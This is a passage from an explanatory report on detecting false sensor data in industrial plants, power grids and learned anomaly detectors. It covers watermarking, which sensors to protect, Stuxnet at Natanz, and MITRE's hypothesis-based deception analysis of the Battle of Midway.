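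Weerakkody and colleagues tested their full design on the four simulated tanks. The attacker could read and change every command and reading, added a constant voltage to the pumps, and tried to subtract its effect from the readings. The monitor did not detect an added 5 volts when the attacker knew the changing matrices. When the attacker knew only the distribution they came from, the monitor easily detected additions of 0.2 and 0.3 volts, even with a false-alarm probability of one in ten million.

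That is a large improvement, although the attacker in this test did not use the device's readings to estimate the matrices. The researchers expect that doing so would help the attacker only slightly if the matrices change at every step, but real equipment may have to change them more slowly. They suggest building the device from circuits with variable resistors and capacitors, but had not done so.

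The plant can also switch at random between several operating modes. This can help the defender work out which sensors are false, and it needs no extra device. But some modes will control the plant less well than others, and the analysis assumes the attacker doesn't use earlier commands and readings.

### Secrets that can be renewed

Past values of a good watermark don't help an attacker predict the next one. With a poor random-number generator they do. Weerakkody and colleagues give the example of a generator that computes each number from the one before:

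Xₙ₊₁ = (a Xₙ + c) mod M

An insider who knows the plant's equations can estimate past watermarks from old commands and readings, then work out the generator's constants a, c and M. The insider can then predict every later watermark until someone changes the constants. Weerakkody and colleagues therefore recommend cryptographically secure generators, whose past output can't be used to predict the next number.

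An unpublished alarm threshold is a much weaker secret because it stays the same. Suppose the tank's threshold is somewhere between 2 and 3 cm, and an attacker can see whether each false reading causes an alarm. The attacker can locate the threshold to within 0.01 cm in seven attempts by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. In a plant, the alarms from failed attempts may expose the attacker. In a public service that accepts or rejects messages, such attempts are hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

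Choosing a new random threshold between 2 and 3 cm for every reading would stop this search but not the attack, because an error just below 2 cm always passes. Randomness helps only if no single false reading can satisfy every version of the check. A watermark meets this condition because a reading that matches the response to a 1 cm rise can't also match the response to a 1 cm fall.

Choosing checks at random has similar limits. Suppose a monitor has four checks and runs one, chosen at random, on each reading. An attacker who can satisfy only three of the checks has a 75% chance of getting one false reading accepted but only a 6% chance of getting ten accepted in a row. Running all four would catch the first false reading, so random selection makes sense mainly when running them all is too slow or causes too many false alarms.

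The hidden features in Predict-Detect are harder to renew than a random number, because the supply of useful features is limited.

An attacker may not need to probe the defender's models if they can train substitutes on similar data. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers who had the defender's models with attackers who trained substitutes. With the real models, the median harm (the change in the main model's output, on a standardised scale) was 0.155. With substitutes of the same type, some trained on only a tenth of the data, it ranged from 0.058 to 0.156. With a substitute of a different type, it was 0.089. Keeping the models private therefore reduced the harm from attackers with similar data in some cases but not in others.

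### Which sensors to protect

Sensors that the attacker can't influence help even if the attacker knows everything about the monitor. The power grid shows why. Liu and colleagues' attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is the error in the estimated state. If some meters are protected, the attack must leave their readings unchanged, so

H_P c = 0

where H_P contains the rows of H for the protected meters. If the protected meters are enough to work out the whole state by themselves, the only solution is c = 0, and no undetectable error remains.

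Which meters the defender protects matters as well as how many. Suppose a small grid has two unknown power flows and four meters. Two meters measure the first flow, one measures the second, and one measures their sum. If the defender protects both meters on the first flow, an attacker can add 5 to the other two readings without being noticed. If the defender instead protects one meter on the first flow and the meter for the sum, the defender can always calculate the second flow by subtracting one trustworthy reading from the other. Chebolu and colleagues credit Bobba and colleagues (2010) and Kim and Poor (2011) with methods for choosing such meters in real grids.

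Complete protection can be expensive because it requires securing at least as many meters as there are unknown quantities, which is 300 of the 1,122 meters in Liu and colleagues' largest test grid. It rules out errors that leave the residual unchanged, but smaller errors can still go undetected if they keep the residual below the alarm threshold.

Learned detectors have no fixed matrix H, but Chebolu and colleagues measure something similar. For any group of sources that an attacker might control, they calculate the smallest change in the detector's residuals per unit of harm to the main model's output:

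Γ = min ‖Jb‖ over all b with u · b = 1

Here b lists the attacker's changes to the sources, J shows how they affect the residuals, and u shows how they affect the output. Suppose two sensors affect the output equally, but a one-unit change moves the residual by 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The margins are 1 and 0.1, so the defender should check the second sensor first.

The researchers tested this on recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels and four main models, which judged the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. One detector flagged 83% of random changes to single channels. But the researchers also examined combinations of one main model and a group of one to four channels. In 65% of these, a small coordinated change could affect the main model's output without noticeably affecting the detector. The best channels to protect also depended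 on which component was being judged. For one pair of channels, the margin was almost 300 times as large for the cooler as for the valve.

They then used the margin to decide which groups of channels to examine first. Each examination was a simulated attack, and a failure meant that the attack made a faulty component look healthier than it was without raising an alarm. The table gives the median number of failures found:

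| How the defender ordered the examinations | First 10 | First 25 | First 50 | First 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| By how close the detector already was to an alarm | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| By how strongly the channels affect the main model | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| By the margin | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Ranking channels by the margin worked much better than ordering them randomly, but no better than ranking them by their effect on the main model. That simpler ranking is a reasonable place to start, though it doesn't show which changes the detector is missing. Neither ranking gives the probability that an attack will succeed. When Chebolu and colleagues pooled the results from different operating conditions, the margin was almost uncorrelated with the harm.

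They also tested what happens when the defender adds direct checks. A model predicted crop yields from rainfall, temperature, irrigated area, fertiliser and acreage. Of the 31 possible groups of these sources, six allowed harmful changes that the detector couldn't pick up. A direct check on fertiliser left two such groups, and adding a second on acreage left none.

### Several models reading the same source

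Adding more models doesn't protect against false data if they all read the same source. At Natanz, another ten detectors reading the looped values would have provided no more information about the real pressure.

Separate equipment isn't necessarily independent either. The plant also had small pressure controllers that could open exhaust valves by themselves. Stuxnet could reach them through the infected main controller, and Langner thinks it changed their calibration so that any pressure looked normal.

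Sensors that work on different physical principles can still share a weakness. Chebolu and colleagues cite work on self-driving cars in which researchers designed physical objects that neither the camera nor the lidar detected. A defender therefore has to consider both how differently the sensors work and what an attacker would need to do to falsify both sets of readings.

At Natanz, the staff's hearing could have provided an independent check, because Stuxnet could falsify the speed shown on a screen but not the sound of the centrifuges. The later version of the malware slowed the centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and then sped them up again. Langner points out that experienced workers in the hall could have heard this if they had taken off their protective headsets.

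### Midway and the evidence a deceiver must hide

When new sensors aren't available, an analyst can still choose which existing evidence to look for. *Midway Revisited*, from the American research organisation MITRE, treats deception as one of several competing hypotheses. Its example is the Battle of Midway in 1942, when the US Navy hid its aircraft carriers, ambushed a Japanese fleet and sank four of the fleet's carriers.

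The analyst first lists possible explanations of the situation, including deception by the enemy. A Bayesian network then links each explanation to the observations it makes likely. The analyst tests how much each possible observation would change the probabilities of the explanations, and uses the results to rank what to look for. The most useful things to look for are those that a deceiver would have to hide.

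Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Japanese analyst had put the probability of an ambush near Midway at 20%. Radio traffic suggesting that the American carriers are far away has a 90% chance of appearing whether they are far away or lying in wait, because the Americans can fake it. Hearing that traffic therefore leaves the probability at 20%. A search aircraft has a 70% chance of finding the carriers if they are near Midway. If it finds nothing, the probability of an ambush falls to 7%, and if it finds them, the analyst knows that the radio traffic was misleading. The search is therefore much more informative than any number of additional radio intercepts.

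An ordinary expectation model would not have flagged the radio traffic, because it looked normal. Comparing hypotheses shows that the traffic would look equally normal during a deception. The method is also meant to distinguish a single source's false report from a deception that affects the whole picture, and to show when the analyst should consider further explanations.

MITRE's analysis illustrates how the Japanese Navy could have used the method, but it did not test the method in the field. Its designers knew how the battle ended, so they knew an ambush belonged on the list of hypotheses. An analyst in 1942 would have had to think of an ambush and estimate the probabilities without knowing the outcome.
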